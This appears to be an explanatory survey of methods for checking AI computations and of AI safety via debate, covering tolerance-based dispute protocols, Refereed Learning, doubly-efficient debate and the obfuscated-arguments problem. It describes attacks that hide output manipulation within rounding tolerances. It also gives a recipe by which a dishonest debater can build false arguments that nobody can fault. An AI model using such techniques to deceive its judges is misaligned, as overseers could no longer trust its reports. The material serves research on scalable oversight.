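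**Calculated limits.** One way to set a limit is to calculate the largest error that rounding could cause. In 32-bit arithmetic, one operation changes its result by at most a fraction u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 parts in 100 million. For a sum of n numbers, the total error is at most about

(n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

For the sum of 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰, this comes to about 24 trillion. The limit correctly accepts both 0 and 0.1, but it would also accept 20 trillion. Numbers in a real network are rarely so far apart in size, but the limit still grows with their sizes, even where positive and negative numbers mostly cancel out.

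A tighter version of the limit assumes that rounding errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, so they partly cancel. It replaces n − 1 with 4√(n − 1), which reduces the factor from 4,096 to 256 for a sum of 4,097 numbers. Under these assumptions, the error stays within the tighter limit at least 99.93% of the time.

**Measured limits.** Yao and colleagues also ran each model on 50 inputs using four types of GPU, and recorded how much each operator's outputs differed between GPUs. They set the limits at three times the largest differences, to leave a safety margin. For language models, these measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the calculated ones.

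They tested what a cheat could hide inside the limits by attacking three models: BERT-large (classifying text), ResNet-152 (classifying images) and Qwen3-8B (predicting the next word). The simulated cheat knew all the limits and added small errors throughout the network, optimised to push its output towards a chosen wrong answer. The table gives the highest success rates, which came from wrong answers that the model already scored almost as highly as its own answer.

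| Error limits | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated, worst case | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |
| Calculated, partly cancelling errors | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Measured | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attacks on the measured limits failed even when Yao and colleagues made those limits three times looser, though a better attack might succeed. No honest run triggered a dispute in tests on 1,000 inputs. These results are encouraging, but zero in 1,000 is compatible with a false-dispute rate of about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 false disputes a day for a service that handles a million requests a day. Yao and colleagues also warn that new GPUs or software may produce honest differences outside the measured limits, so somebody has to keep the measurements up to date.

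Another drawback of the measured limits is that the verdict is reliable only if most of a committee is honest. A referee can check a calculated limit by verifying one mathematical proof, but to apply a measured limit, TAO has the committee rerun the disputed operator and vote. Refereed delegation avoids relying on an honest majority, but TAO relies on one when a cheat has stayed within the calculated limits.

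In return, TAO adds little overhead. Its settings slowed Qwen3-8B by about 0.3%, while RepOps slowed inference by 58% or more. A dispute took 11 to 13 rounds and used about 2 million gas, and the challenger did between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computation as one run of the model.

A difference within the limits can still change a model's text. If two candidate words have scores of 7.300001 and 7.300002, honest servers may choose different ones, and the rest of their output may then differ too. Yao and colleagues suggest agreeing beforehand on a rule for near-ties, such as taking the first word alphabetically. Honest servers could still disagree about whether two scores count as a near-tie.

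### Lower precision leaves more room to cheat

TAO's tests used 32-bit numbers. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, found that a cheating server could escape detection when computations use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. They studied a system that reruns randomly chosen parts of a computation on protected hardware and compares the results within a tolerance. In many configurations, the change needed to alter a model's output was no larger than bfloat16's ordinary rounding differences, so a tolerance loose enough to accept honest servers' results would also accept the altered ones.

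With 32-bit numbers, the rounding differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, well below the smallest successful attack. Jin and colleagues note that a provider answering customers in real time would rarely be able to work out such an attack fast enough. They don't regard this as a guarantee, however, and recommend at least 32-bit precision for checking inference.

Cheating for a simpler motive, such as saving money, is easier to catch. *DiFR* (2025) statistically compares a provider's outputs with those from a rerun. It reliably detected providers that had compressed a model's weights to 4 bits, even when honest providers used a mixture of GPUs and software. With that mixture, however, it sometimes missed small changes, such as a slightly wrong setting for how randomly the model picks words.

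### Correct execution and true outputs

All these systems check whether a server ran a network as specified, not whether the network's output is true. If a language model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney, two honest servers will return that identical wrong answer, and the client will accept it without a dispute. Similarly, a dispute over training can show that a server used the agreed data and settings, but those may still produce a bad model.

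The difference is easy to miss when the computation is itself an evaluation. Gensyn, which developed Verde, uses Verde in a service for evaluating AI systems. According to Gensyn's *Introducing Judge*, several providers run the same evaluation, and Verde finds the operator at which their results diverge. A client can therefore confirm that the agreed evaluation program produced a particular verdict, but if that program is biased, every honest provider will reproduce the bias.

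### Refereed Learning

A client who cares about accuracy needs some access to the truth. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti and colleagues, October 2025) provides this access through two competing servers and at most one experiment by the client.

Ordinary refereed delegation can't compare two black-box models in this way. Having their code wouldn't help, because it determines what a model predicts but not whether the prediction is right.

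The savings are largest when both models are rarely wrong. Suppose there are 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, about a trillion, and each has a true answer of yes or no. Model X is wrong on 100 of them and model Y on 150 others. A randomly chosen input has about a 1 in 4.4 billion chance of being one that either model gets wrong. Where the models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so only the 250 inputs on which they differ matter for comparing their accuracy.

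The client can't find those inputs itself, so it gets a reliable count of them, 250, from the game in which one server states a total and the other points to a false half. It then picks a random number from 1 to 250, say 137, and asks the servers for the 137th input on which the models differ. It plays the game again to check that exactly 136 such inputs come before that one. Repeating this gives the client a fair sample. Y is wrong on about 60% of the sampled inputs, so a sample of 100 identifies X as the better model about 97% of the time.

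Canetti and colleagues prove that, apart from a small chance of failure, the chosen model's error rate is at most (1 + ε) times the better model's. The client can make ε as small as it likes, but the sample must grow with 1/ε². The client needs only one experiment, however rare the errors are. With a single untrusted server, the same precision would require the true answers for almost all of the trillion inputs. If some mistakes are worse than others, the guarantee weakens to a factor of 3 + ε.

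With only one server, the client would need many experiments even for a rougher comparison. An earlier single-server method requires on the order of 100 true answers, which the client hides from the server, to estimate an error rate to within one percentage point.

The client must be able to choose which case to test, and must know how likely each input is. If it can only collect random examples with their true answers, it needs at least about 100 of them for a precision of one percentage point, even with two servers. The servers may also need an enormous amount of computation. Letting them read the models' code doesn't remove this problem in general, because a fast protocol could then solve logic puzzles that computer scientists believe take exponential time. The servers can be fast in some special cases, such as when each model depends on only a few known bits of the input.

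Even then, the client learns only which model is more accurate. Both may be poor, and the better one may still be wrong about the case the client cares about. The method also needs an experiment that can settle a disputed case, and no such experiment exists for many of the questions people ask AI systems.

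## Debate in which a human judges the single disputed step

For many of these questions, the only test available is a person's judgement. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed making that judgement part of the step function. In their *doubly-efficient debate*, two AI systems run a program that contains questions for a human, and they narrow any disagreement about the result to one step. If that step is a question, a human answers it. The debate is doubly efficient because an honest debater does little more work than the program requires, and the judge does far less.

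### The judgement oracle

The paper's main example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher plans a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. The steps are to search for relevant studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and run a standard statistical analysis on those trials. A computer can do the statistics, but nobody can write a complete rule for what counts as a clear flaw.

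Brown-Cohen and his co-authors therefore model human judgement as an *oracle*, a function O that takes an l-bit question and returns yes or no. The plan becomes a program M that can query O and get the answer in a single step. All of M's other steps follow ordinary rules. The model assumes nothing about how O reaches its answers, so O can also stand for a search engine or a sensor.

If O always gives the same answer to the same question, M is a deterministic computation with one correct trace. A trace that ends in a false result must then contain at least one wrong step, as on a processor, but here that step may be a false report of what a human would say.

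When a debater needs an answer from O, it predicts what people would say from what it learned in training, while the judge asks real people. The human time required therefore depends only on the judge's questions, which people answer during training. Once the system is in use, the debate runs without human answers, and users trust the first debater's answer unless the second points out a flaw.

### Bisection with a human step

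Debater A claims that M's output is yes, and debater B disputes it. They bisect M's run as in Arbitrum's original protocol, with A giving the midpoints and B choosing the half it considers wrong. The judge, a program that can consult a human, then checks the one remaining step.

Suppose the search finds 1,024 studies and M makes one query about each, asking whether it has a clear methodological flaw. M's state is the number of the next study and a list of the studies kept so far. A wrongly discards study 700, a sound trial in which caffeine made no difference, and reports a benefit that would disappear if M included it. A's list is correct up to study 512, so B disputes the second half. By study 768 the list should contain study 700 but doesn't, so B disputes the stretch from 513 to 768. After ten rounds only study 700 is left. A human reads it and finds no clear flaw, so A loses, and the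 human doesn't have to read the other 1,023 studies.

As in refereed delegation, an honest party always wins. Whatever midpoint a dishonest A gives, at least one half of the claimed computation is false, and B can find a false half by running M from the start of each half. These reruns take about 2T steps over the whole dispute for a program of T steps.

A sends complete states instead of hashes, so the protocol works even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. This requires the judge to process about log₂ T states of size S, which a computer can do. The human answers at most one question, however long M runs.

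### Cross-examination instead of commitments

A second protocol avoids sending complete states. A writes out the whole transcript of M's run, including every answer it attributes to O, and B names one step it considers wrong. The judge looks up only the parts of the transcript that this step depends on. In the caffeine example, B would name study 700. An honest B can always find an error in a false transcript, because it can run M itself and compare the results.

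A must not be able to change its transcript after seeing B's objection. On a rollup, a Merkle root prevents this. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge can use cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano brought to debate. The judge questions separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with one another. A fresh copy of A receives only a request for the entry on study 700, without B's objection, so it can't adapt its answer to the objection. Developers can get a fresh copy of a language model by removing the earlier messages from its context. The guarantee depends on keeping the copies apart, and it would fail if a model could leave notes for its other copies.

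Cross-examination reduces the judge's time from about S log T to about l log T, where l is the length of one question, such as the text of one study. The human still answers at most one question.

Both protocols require the honest debater to predict every human answer correctly. If A predicts 99% of the answers correctly, it will get about ten of the 1,024 wrong, and B can win by naming any of them, even one that makes no difference to the conclusion. Honest servers with different GPUs had a similar problem with rounding.

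### When people disagree about the answer

Two people may also disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw. To allow for this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat each answer from O as random. For each question, A states the probability that a human would say yes. Suppose the question is whether a study has a clear flaw, A states 3/4, and B objects. The judge then asks a number of people. A wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise B wins.

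M still needs a yes-or-no answer before it can continue. If A could choose that answer, it could state the correct probability every time and still discard only the studies in which caffeine didn't help. The debaters therefore draw the answer at random together. Each supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part, which gives a random result as long as at least one debater is honest. The answer is yes if the result is no greater than A's stated probability. If B never objects, the judge accepts M's output.

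The judge can't detect a very small error in a stated probability, and many small errors can add up to a large one. Suppose M outputs yes if a human finds a flaw in any of the 1,024 studies, and in truth nobody would find one. A states a probability of 1/1,024 for each study instead of zero. The chance that at least one draw comes out as yes is then

1 − (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 63%.

In general, errors of about 1/T at each step can change the result of a program with T steps. Estimating a probability to within δ takes on the order of 1/δ² answers, so ruling out such errors could take about T² human judgements. Having people answer all of M's questions would take far fewer judgements.

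The guarantee is therefore useful only for programs that are less sensitive than this. Suppose O and another oracle O′ differ by at most δ in their probability of answering yes to any single question. M is *K-Lipschitz* at O if, for every such O′ and every input,

|P(M outputs yes with O) − P(M outputs yes with O′)| < K × δ.

Every program of T steps satisfies this condition for some K of order T, and the program that looks for any flaw needs a K of about 1,000. A program that asks 1,001 questions and takes the majority answer can have a much smaller K. K is about 25 if people are evenly split on every question, and about 2.3 if they say yes to each question 90% of the time, because the probability of a yes then has to fall to around one half before the majority changes.

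The judge needs to estimate one disputed probability to within a margin proportional to 1/K, which takes a number of human judgements proportional to K². This number doesn't grow with T, but debate reduces the number of judgements needed only if K is well below √T. For the evenly split majority vote, K² is about 640, not much less than the 1,001 questions in the program.

With the constants in the printed proof, even K = 1 would require about 20 million judgements on the disputed question. The proof shows how the number of judgements grows, but it doesn't indicate how many people a real debate would need. A cruder test can need far fewer. For example, about 300 people are enough to tell a true probability of 75% from one of 65% with roughly 96% reliability.

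The table gives the costs of the three protocols, leaving out constant factors except where the human answers a single question.

| Protocol | Work for an honest debater | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | T log T | S log T | At most 1 |
| Cross-examination | T log T | l log T | At most 1 |
| Debate with random answers | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

With random answers, an honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, whether defending a true claim or attacking a false one. Taking the majority verdict of 101 separate debates would raise the chance of a correct verdict to about 98%.

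Here, "correct" means the conclusion the plan would produce if people answered all its questions. If most people overlook a subtle statistical error, an honest A must state a low probability that they would find it, and the study with the error will probably stay in the analysis. The paper does not settle whether debate can still work when O is wrong about some questions.

A can propose and justify the plan, so the researcher doesn't have to write it. M then begins with questions about whether each part of the plan is sound. The human workload stays the same, but an honest A has to come up with a plan whose justification people would accept if they read it carefully.

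### Why one prover is not enough

Some rollups have replaced bisection with a succinct proof from a single server. This works because everyone knows the exact rule for each step of the computation, so the server can translate the rule into mathematics. Nobody can translate a human's judgement of study 700 in this way.

Classical proof systems must use the details of how a step is computed. The one-round protocol for circuits, for example, checks a layer's polynomial at a random point, which usually corresponds to none of the layer's original values. For additions and multiplications, anyone can calculate the correct value at that point. A person can judge study 700 or study 701, but most random points correspond to no study, so the verifier would have no question to ask the person.

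Complexity theorists say that a result *relativises* if it still holds when the computation can consult any black box. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute has argued that an interactive proof must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The best-known results for a single prover don't, and Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that cryptography can't overcome this limitation in general. They considered programs of t steps that may consult a random oracle, a black box that gives an unpredictable but fixed answer to each question. With a single prover, no protocol lets a verifier check all such programs using a number of oracle queries that grows more slowly than t, even if the prover and verifier can exchange many messages and the prover has limited computing power. A random oracle is very unlike a person, but a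 method that works for every black box must also work for a random oracle.

For example, suppose M asks a human 1,024 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yes answers is even. A dishonest prover changes one answer and runs M correctly on the altered list. The output is wrong, but every step except that one answer follows the rules. A verifier who checks 100 answers at random will miss the false one about 90% of the time. In a debate, B can predict the human's answers and tell the judge which one to check.

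### Single-prover proofs for robust conclusions

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate needs two equally capable AI systems with the right incentives to argue, and that one of them must be truthful. The paper shows that a single prover is enough if the conclusion doesn't depend on a small number of answers. A computation is *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Making the output of an ε-robust computation false requires more than that fraction of false answers, so a random sample of the answers will probably include one.

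*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a majority vote. Suppose a conclusion about caffeine holds if most of 99 papers support it. If the prover says that 66 papers do and the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false. Each random check has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim, and ten checks find at least one about 95% of the time. If the prover says that only 50 papers support the conclusion, one false claim is enough to make the conclusion wrong, so the verifier has to check all 50.

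In the most efficient protocol from Chen and colleagues for robust computations, the prover lists all of M's questions with their answers and commits to the list with a Merkle root. The prover then gives a succinct proof that M outputs yes when it uses those answers. Such a proof is possible because it covers only M's ordinary steps, not whether the answers are true. To test the answers, the verifier opens a random sample of entries and queries O with those questions. The sample size is proportional to 1/ε and doesn't depend on the length of the list. With ε at 5%, a sample of 60 would miss every false answer less than 5% of the time.

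The other protocol needs no robustness and only one oracle query, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to polynomials that encode its questions and answers, and the verifier compares them with the oracle at one random point. One point is enough because a false answer changes the result at almost every point. Any database can be extended into such a polynomial, but someone with access to the whole database has to calculate the new values. No extension of this kind is known for human judgement.

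Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a conclusion isn't very meaningful if a few different answers would overturn it. They suggest that developers could make some tasks robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

This redundancy protects against careless people but does little against a dishonest prover. Suppose an AI system drafts a contract with 1,000 clauses and five people would judge each clause. To hide one harmful clause, the prover has to falsify only three of the 5,000 answers. Contracts are one of the examples that motivated doubly-efficient debate, because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. In a debate, B can point to the clause that contains such an error.

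Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, extended the single-prover approach to computations that continue over time, such as a long conversation with an AI system. The prover keeps one short proof and updates it after each step. For robust computations, the verifier holds a secret key that hides which answers it will check. If the prover could work out which few answers the verifier would check, it could get those right and falsify the rest. Goldwasser and Kalai used this idea to prove that robustness alone doesn't allow deterministic checking by the public with short public parameters and few oracle queries.

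They also considered an oracle that signs its answers. The prover then can't invent an answer, so the computation doesn't have to be robust, and the verifier doesn't need to consult the oracle. This suits an online database that can sign each reply automatically. But if the oracle is human judgement, people would have to answer and sign every question in M, which is the work debate is meant to save.

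### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by *debate query complexity*, which it defines as the smallest number of bits a judge has to read, from the input and the debate transcript together, to reach the correct verdict.

Suppose a circuit with s gates can solve a yes-or-no problem. A writes down the value of every gate, and B writes the number of a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then reads A's values for the gate and its two inputs. The total is

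log₂ s + 3.

For a circuit with a million gates, this comes to about 23 bits.

No debate can let the judge read far fewer bits on an input of similar size. If a judge reads q bits, choosing each one based on those already read, there are fewer than 2^q places the judge could ever look. If the correct answer can depend on any of the n input bits, all n must be among those places, so q must be at least log₂ n. For an input of a million bits, the minimum is about 20. Letting the judge choose places at random, with an error rate of up to one third, lowers the minimum by no more than three bits.

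The paper also proves that a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem in PSPACE, the class that debate between perfect players can settle. For a million-bit input, it gives a practical figure of about 20 bits regardless of the problem's difficulty, but harder problems can require more because the proportionality constant may be larger than 1. The general formula allows up to 43 bits for a problem that needs a circuit with a trillion gates.

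Showing that a particular problem needs many more bits would be difficult. A proof that a specific problem in NP needs at least log₂ n + 6 bits would imply that any circuit for that problem has at least 8n gates. The best lower bound anyone has proved for such a problem is about 5n.

Most of the bits the judge reads only specify where to look, and following them takes no human judgement. The results also assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge whose rules everyone knows. It is still an open question how the numbers change when the debaters have limited computing power or when a human has to judge the questions.

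### The transcript an honest debater must produce

The protocol reduces the judge's work only if an honest A runs M from beginning to end and an honest B can do the same to find A's error. A human must also be able to check each step. This is realistic for the meta-analysis, since an AI system can read 1,024 studies and write a justification for each decision.

For other questions, the version a human can check may be far too long. An AI system might have learned to recognise toxic chemicals from millions of examples without being able to explain how. A justification that people could check might have to go through much of the training data. If it had 10¹⁵ steps and the system could write a billion an hour, writing it out would take about 114 years. The system's own calculation might take a second, but the judge can't check it because its steps mean nothing to a human.

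Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only work that people could have verified by reading a complete transcript, even if that would have taken a very long time. In the more ambitious original debate proposal, debaters with unlimited computing power could argue about transcripts too long for anyone to write. They would make claims about large parts of the argument and break down only the disputed claims. The problem of obfuscated arguments is that a debater with limited computing power may be unable to tell which of these claims is false.

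## Human physics debates in which neither side could find the flaw

Human debaters ran into this problem in experiments that began at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Two people who knew some physics debated, and a third who knew little judged. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues argued in *Writeup* that a physicist whose pay depends on how good an answer looks to a layperson has an incentive to be lazy or wrong, and that an AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics would have the same incentive if developers trained it on human ratings. They used people because rules that get honest answers from human experts might therefore also work for AI systems.

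### The questions and the rules

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a careful grasp of concepts but little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. One debater had to defend the right answer honestly, while the other could defend a wrong answer by any means. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

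In the earliest debates, the two sides exchanged short messages. Honest debaters didn't reliably win, even when the judges were clever, motivated and spent about an hour on a debate. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, changed the subject and used words in two senses. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases and water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but no water has to spill. If the term includes the air, the displacement doesn't change. The debater could switch to whichever meaning helped defend the step being challenged.

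The team then introduced a structured format in which, each round, both debaters support their position with two to four claims, using at most 250 characters, and object to each other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, and the judge decides the whole debate on the final round, which should concern a small point. Cross-examination, which doubly-efficient debate later adopted, made it harder for debaters to switch between meanings.

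Barnes and Christiano also made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can accept this loss because exposing the flaw wins the debate, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points without finding a flaw.

Suitable judges were also hard to find. Workers hired online were often inattentive, so the team began to screen them. A judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. The wrong answer showed that the debate questions would be hard for them.

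### False arguments that nobody could fault

Barnes found a weakness in this approach while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes was confident that, without friction, both pipes squirt equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, Barnes used Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt further. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say which step was at fault.

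A judge might still prefer the perpetual-motion argument because it is simpler. But the judge would then be comparing two whole arguments, which is much harder in an unfamiliar subject than checking one small claim.

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying. They published examples about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each example is a tree with the false answer at the top, and below each claim are the claims that are supposed to imply it. Somewhere in the tree, a claim is false or doesn't follow from the claims below it. At the early branches, they couldn't tell which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without looking at every claim.

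The evidence for this is informal. The team had a target for judges' accuracy, but it gave up statistical comparisons early to find and fix failures one at a time. In a 2021 interview with Filan, Barnes said the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that a dishonest debater can produce such arguments at will. They had made up a number of them, "eyeballed" them and judged that a practised debater could get good at producing them. They also hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. The experiments therefore didn't measure how often an honest expert fails to find the flaw, or how often a judge then gives the wrong verdict.

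### How to build such an argument

Barnes and Christiano describe a recipe that a debater can follow without knowing where the flaw will be. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim must also sound like something an honest debater would say and be strong enough to support the answer. The debater then claims that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both claims by repeating the procedure.

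They give a version in formal logic, where we can work out exactly what happens. The statement "X ⇒ Y" means "if X, then Y", and is false only when X is true and Y is false. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false statement F. The debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both A and A ⇒ F, which together imply F. The debater then uses two more such statements, B and C, to split each of these claims in two.

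| Claim | When it is false |
|---|---|
| B ⇒ A | A is false and B is true |
| (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | A is false and B is false |
| C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A is true and C is true |
| (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Ten levels of splitting produce 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. At every level, one half of the disputed argument is wrong, as in a false trace. An honest server can identify that half by running the program, but an honest debater who doesn't know whether A, B and C are true has to guess. The chance of guessing correctly all ten times is 1 in 1,024.

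A dishonest debater can do something similar with numbers. Barnes and colleagues consider two debaters who know the true total for a large range, can count exactly within small blocks, and can only estimate anything in between. Suppose the range contains 1,024 blocks and the dishonest debater claims a total that is 16 too high. The dishonest debater estimates the count for each half and adds half of the remaining discrepancy to each estimate, so each half is 8 too high on average. After ten halvings the average excess is 16/1,024, or 1/64, so if the estimates are good, the claim about the last block is usually correct and the judge finds nothing wrong. In the similar game from *Refereed Learning*, the honest server always wins because it knows the true total of every half.

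### What the judge sees

A dishonest debater who presents an obfuscated argument says it is probably sound, and the honest opponent says it probably contains an error somewhere. A dishonest opponent can make the same complaint about an honest debater's long, correct argument. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other doubts without being able to point to a mistake. Checking individual steps is unlikely to show the judge which case it is, because almost every step in the dishonest argument is correct too.

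Very small doubts are enough to make the complaint plausible. If an argument needs 25 claims to be true and each has an independent 4% chance of being false, the chance that all of them are true is only 36%. Barnes and Christiano drew up some honest argument trees for comparison, and each already had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The largest disagreement at the bottom of the trees was over whether a claim was almost certain or 96% likely. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about such a claim, which is probably too much to ask.

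If the honest debater could convince the judge that the opponent should be able to find any mistake in the argument, the opponent's failure to find one would count in the argument's favour. But the honest debater may not know whether the opponent has this ability, or may know it only from experience that is hard to explain to a layperson.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate is reliable only when an argument is short enough for the debaters to find a single flaw by searching, or so robust that overturning it would take many flaws. If debaters had unlimited computing power, debate with cross-examination could settle every problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems with exponentially long proofs. Barnes and Christiano expect debaters with realistic limits to settle only problems in MA, where a debater can write out the whole proof. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*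 (2025) treats obfuscated arguments as the main reason a debate might give a different answer from the full human-checkable argument.

### A number with no factors

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, to illustrate the problem. The honest debater says the number has factors other than 1 and itself, and the dishonest debater denies it.

A much smaller number shows how someone can know that factors exist without knowing what they are. If n is a prime greater than 2, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n always leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 8,051 the remainder is 2,274, so 8,051 isn't prime. The remainder doesn't reveal the factors, which are 83 and 97.

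A dishonest debater who claims that 8,051 is prime only has to rule out factors up to 89, because the smaller factor can't exceed the square root. The debater could divide the numbers from 2 to 89 into eight intervals and claim that none of them contains a factor. Only the claim about 79 to 89 is false. With a number this small, the honest debater can find the factor 83 by trial and error. With RSA-2048, the honest debater knows that one of the claims must be false, but finding out which would be a step toward factoring the number.

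The honest debater's own argument is the result of a primality test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater can say that this proof must contain a mistake they can't locate. The debaters now appear to be in the same position, since each claims that the other's argument has a flaw that is too hard to find.

However, Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The proof for the primality test is fairly short, so anyone who looked for a mistake in it would probably find one. Searching for the factors of a 617-digit number is so difficult that failing to find any tells us very little. A judge could understand this difference and learn to distrust arguments of the second kind. The physics arguments worry Barnes and Christiano more because honest and dishonest ones look alike.

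### Two oracles

In 2024, Brown-Cohen and Irving formalised the problem by adding a second oracle to their model of doubly-efficient debate. The first oracle, H, still stands for human judgement. The second, D, stands for what an AI debater can judge using the shortcuts it has learned. Both can now answer "unknown" as well as yes or no. D can answer every question H can, and some that H can't.

The model assumes that a program that consults only H can reproduce any answer from D, but that this may take many steps. Human judgement and the AI's reasoning are both computations, and one ordinary computer can imitate another with only a polynomial slowdown, but even a polynomial slowdown can make the number of steps unmanageable. If an AI system needs t steps and the human-checkable version needs t¹⁰⁰, ten steps of reasoning become 10¹⁰⁰, which is more than anyone could write out.

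Even a much smaller slowdown is a problem. Suppose a program takes t steps, may consult D at each one, and needs t human-checkable steps to justify each answer from D. The full human-checkable transcript then has t² steps, or a trillion if t is a million. A debate with two levels appears to avoid most of this work:

1. Debater A writes out the t steps of the program, including the answers it attributes to D.
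2. Debater B picks one answer that it considers false.
3. A writes out the t human-checkable steps behind that answer.
4. B picks one of these steps, and the judge checks it with H.

A writes only 2t steps, or two million instead of a trillion. With k levels, A would write about kt steps instead of tᵏ.

This works if B knows which of A's answers is false. But suppose D's true answer to all t questions is "unknown". A can still write yes or no for each question, and in the worst case only one of these answers is wrong and neither debater knows which. To be sure of finding it, B must check all t answers. Each check takes t steps, so B does t² steps in total, which is the work the two levels were supposed to save. If B checks only one answer, it has one chance in a million of finding the error.

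The factoring example fits this model. A divides the possible factors into t intervals and says that none contains a factor, but D doesn't know whether that is true. Testing whether a number is prime is easy, but A has replaced that question with a list of questions about whether each interval contains a factor, which neither debater can answer.

### Planting problems with known answers

In such a debate, A may have given only one wrong answer, but it has claimed t times to know something it doesn't. Brown-Cohen and Irving explored a way for B to expose this. B makes up a similar problem whose answer it secretly knows, and gives it to a copy of A that hasn't seen the debate.

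For factoring, B chooses two large primes, multiplies them and asks the copy of A about the result. If the copy says that none of the intervals contains a factor, B reveals one of the primes and shows that A makes such claims without knowing whether they are true. B doesn't have to solve a hard problem, because multiplying two primes is easy.

The method works only if B can make such problems and A cannot tell them apart from the real ones. If B chose its primes in an unusual way, A might recognise the planted problem and truthfully answer "unknown".

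A reader of the proposal objected that A could also answer "unknown" simply because it doesn't know the factors of the new number. That answer would count against A only if the judge had reason to believe that the new problem was about as hard as the original. According to the reply, this was correct, and nobody yet knew how to state such a similarity assumption usefully.

For some problems, B can't plant anything. Suppose h is a cryptographic hash function that takes two strings, x and w, and returns 256 bits. The question is whether, for a given x, some w makes h(x, w) all zeros. Anyone can check a proposed w immediately. But to plant such a problem, B would need a pair of strings whose hash is all zeros, and finding even one should take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

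Planting is easy in a slightly different problem, which specifies both x and a target y and asks whether some w gives h(x, w) = y. B can choose x and w at random and calculate y from them. Without knowing w, nobody can feasibly distinguish this y from a random one. Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that the important difference is B's freedom to choose the output.

They also considered requiring that each problem and its reverse be about equally common. B could then propose a random solution and, if it failed the test, reverse the test so that it passed. But reversing a test can turn an easy problem into a very hard one. It is easy to find out whether a road network has a route between two towns of at most a certain length, but NP-hard to find out whether it has a route longer than that which visits no town twice. A debater who could answer every question in the original set might therefore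 fail on the planted ones.

It remains unclear which problems let B plant questions this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later developed a different protocol for arguments whose conclusions don't depend too precisely on their sub-claims.

### Would the argument look suspicious?

Barnes and Christiano argue that an honest argument, like an obfuscated one, can be long and complicated or differ from the reasons that led the debater to the answer, so these features may not distinguish the two. An expert may reach a conclusion quickly by intuition, then need a long chain of claims to justify it to a layperson. That chain will not match the expert's own thinking, and an error in any step could undermine it.

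Another suggestion is to let the honest debater argue that the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes considered this the obvious next step but expected the reasons to be hard to defend in a debate. An experienced physicist may feel that one approach to a problem will get messy and another will be cleaner, without being able to prove it to someone who has never solved such problems.

The effect might also be peculiar to physics, or to the few people who took part. Barnes couldn't rule this out without more experiments, but told Filan that the problem could be worse in less familiar subjects. In mechanics, Barnes might notice that an argument looked odd because energy arguments are usually simpler, but would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics. Hidden errors are not limited to physics, since mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.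 But this doesn't show that a dishonest debater could produce such a proof on demand.

The debaters could also write out their complete arguments before the debate and then quote from each other's text. Barnes agreed that this would work and was close to how debate might run in practice. But it limits debate to arguments short enough to write out in terms the judge can understand.

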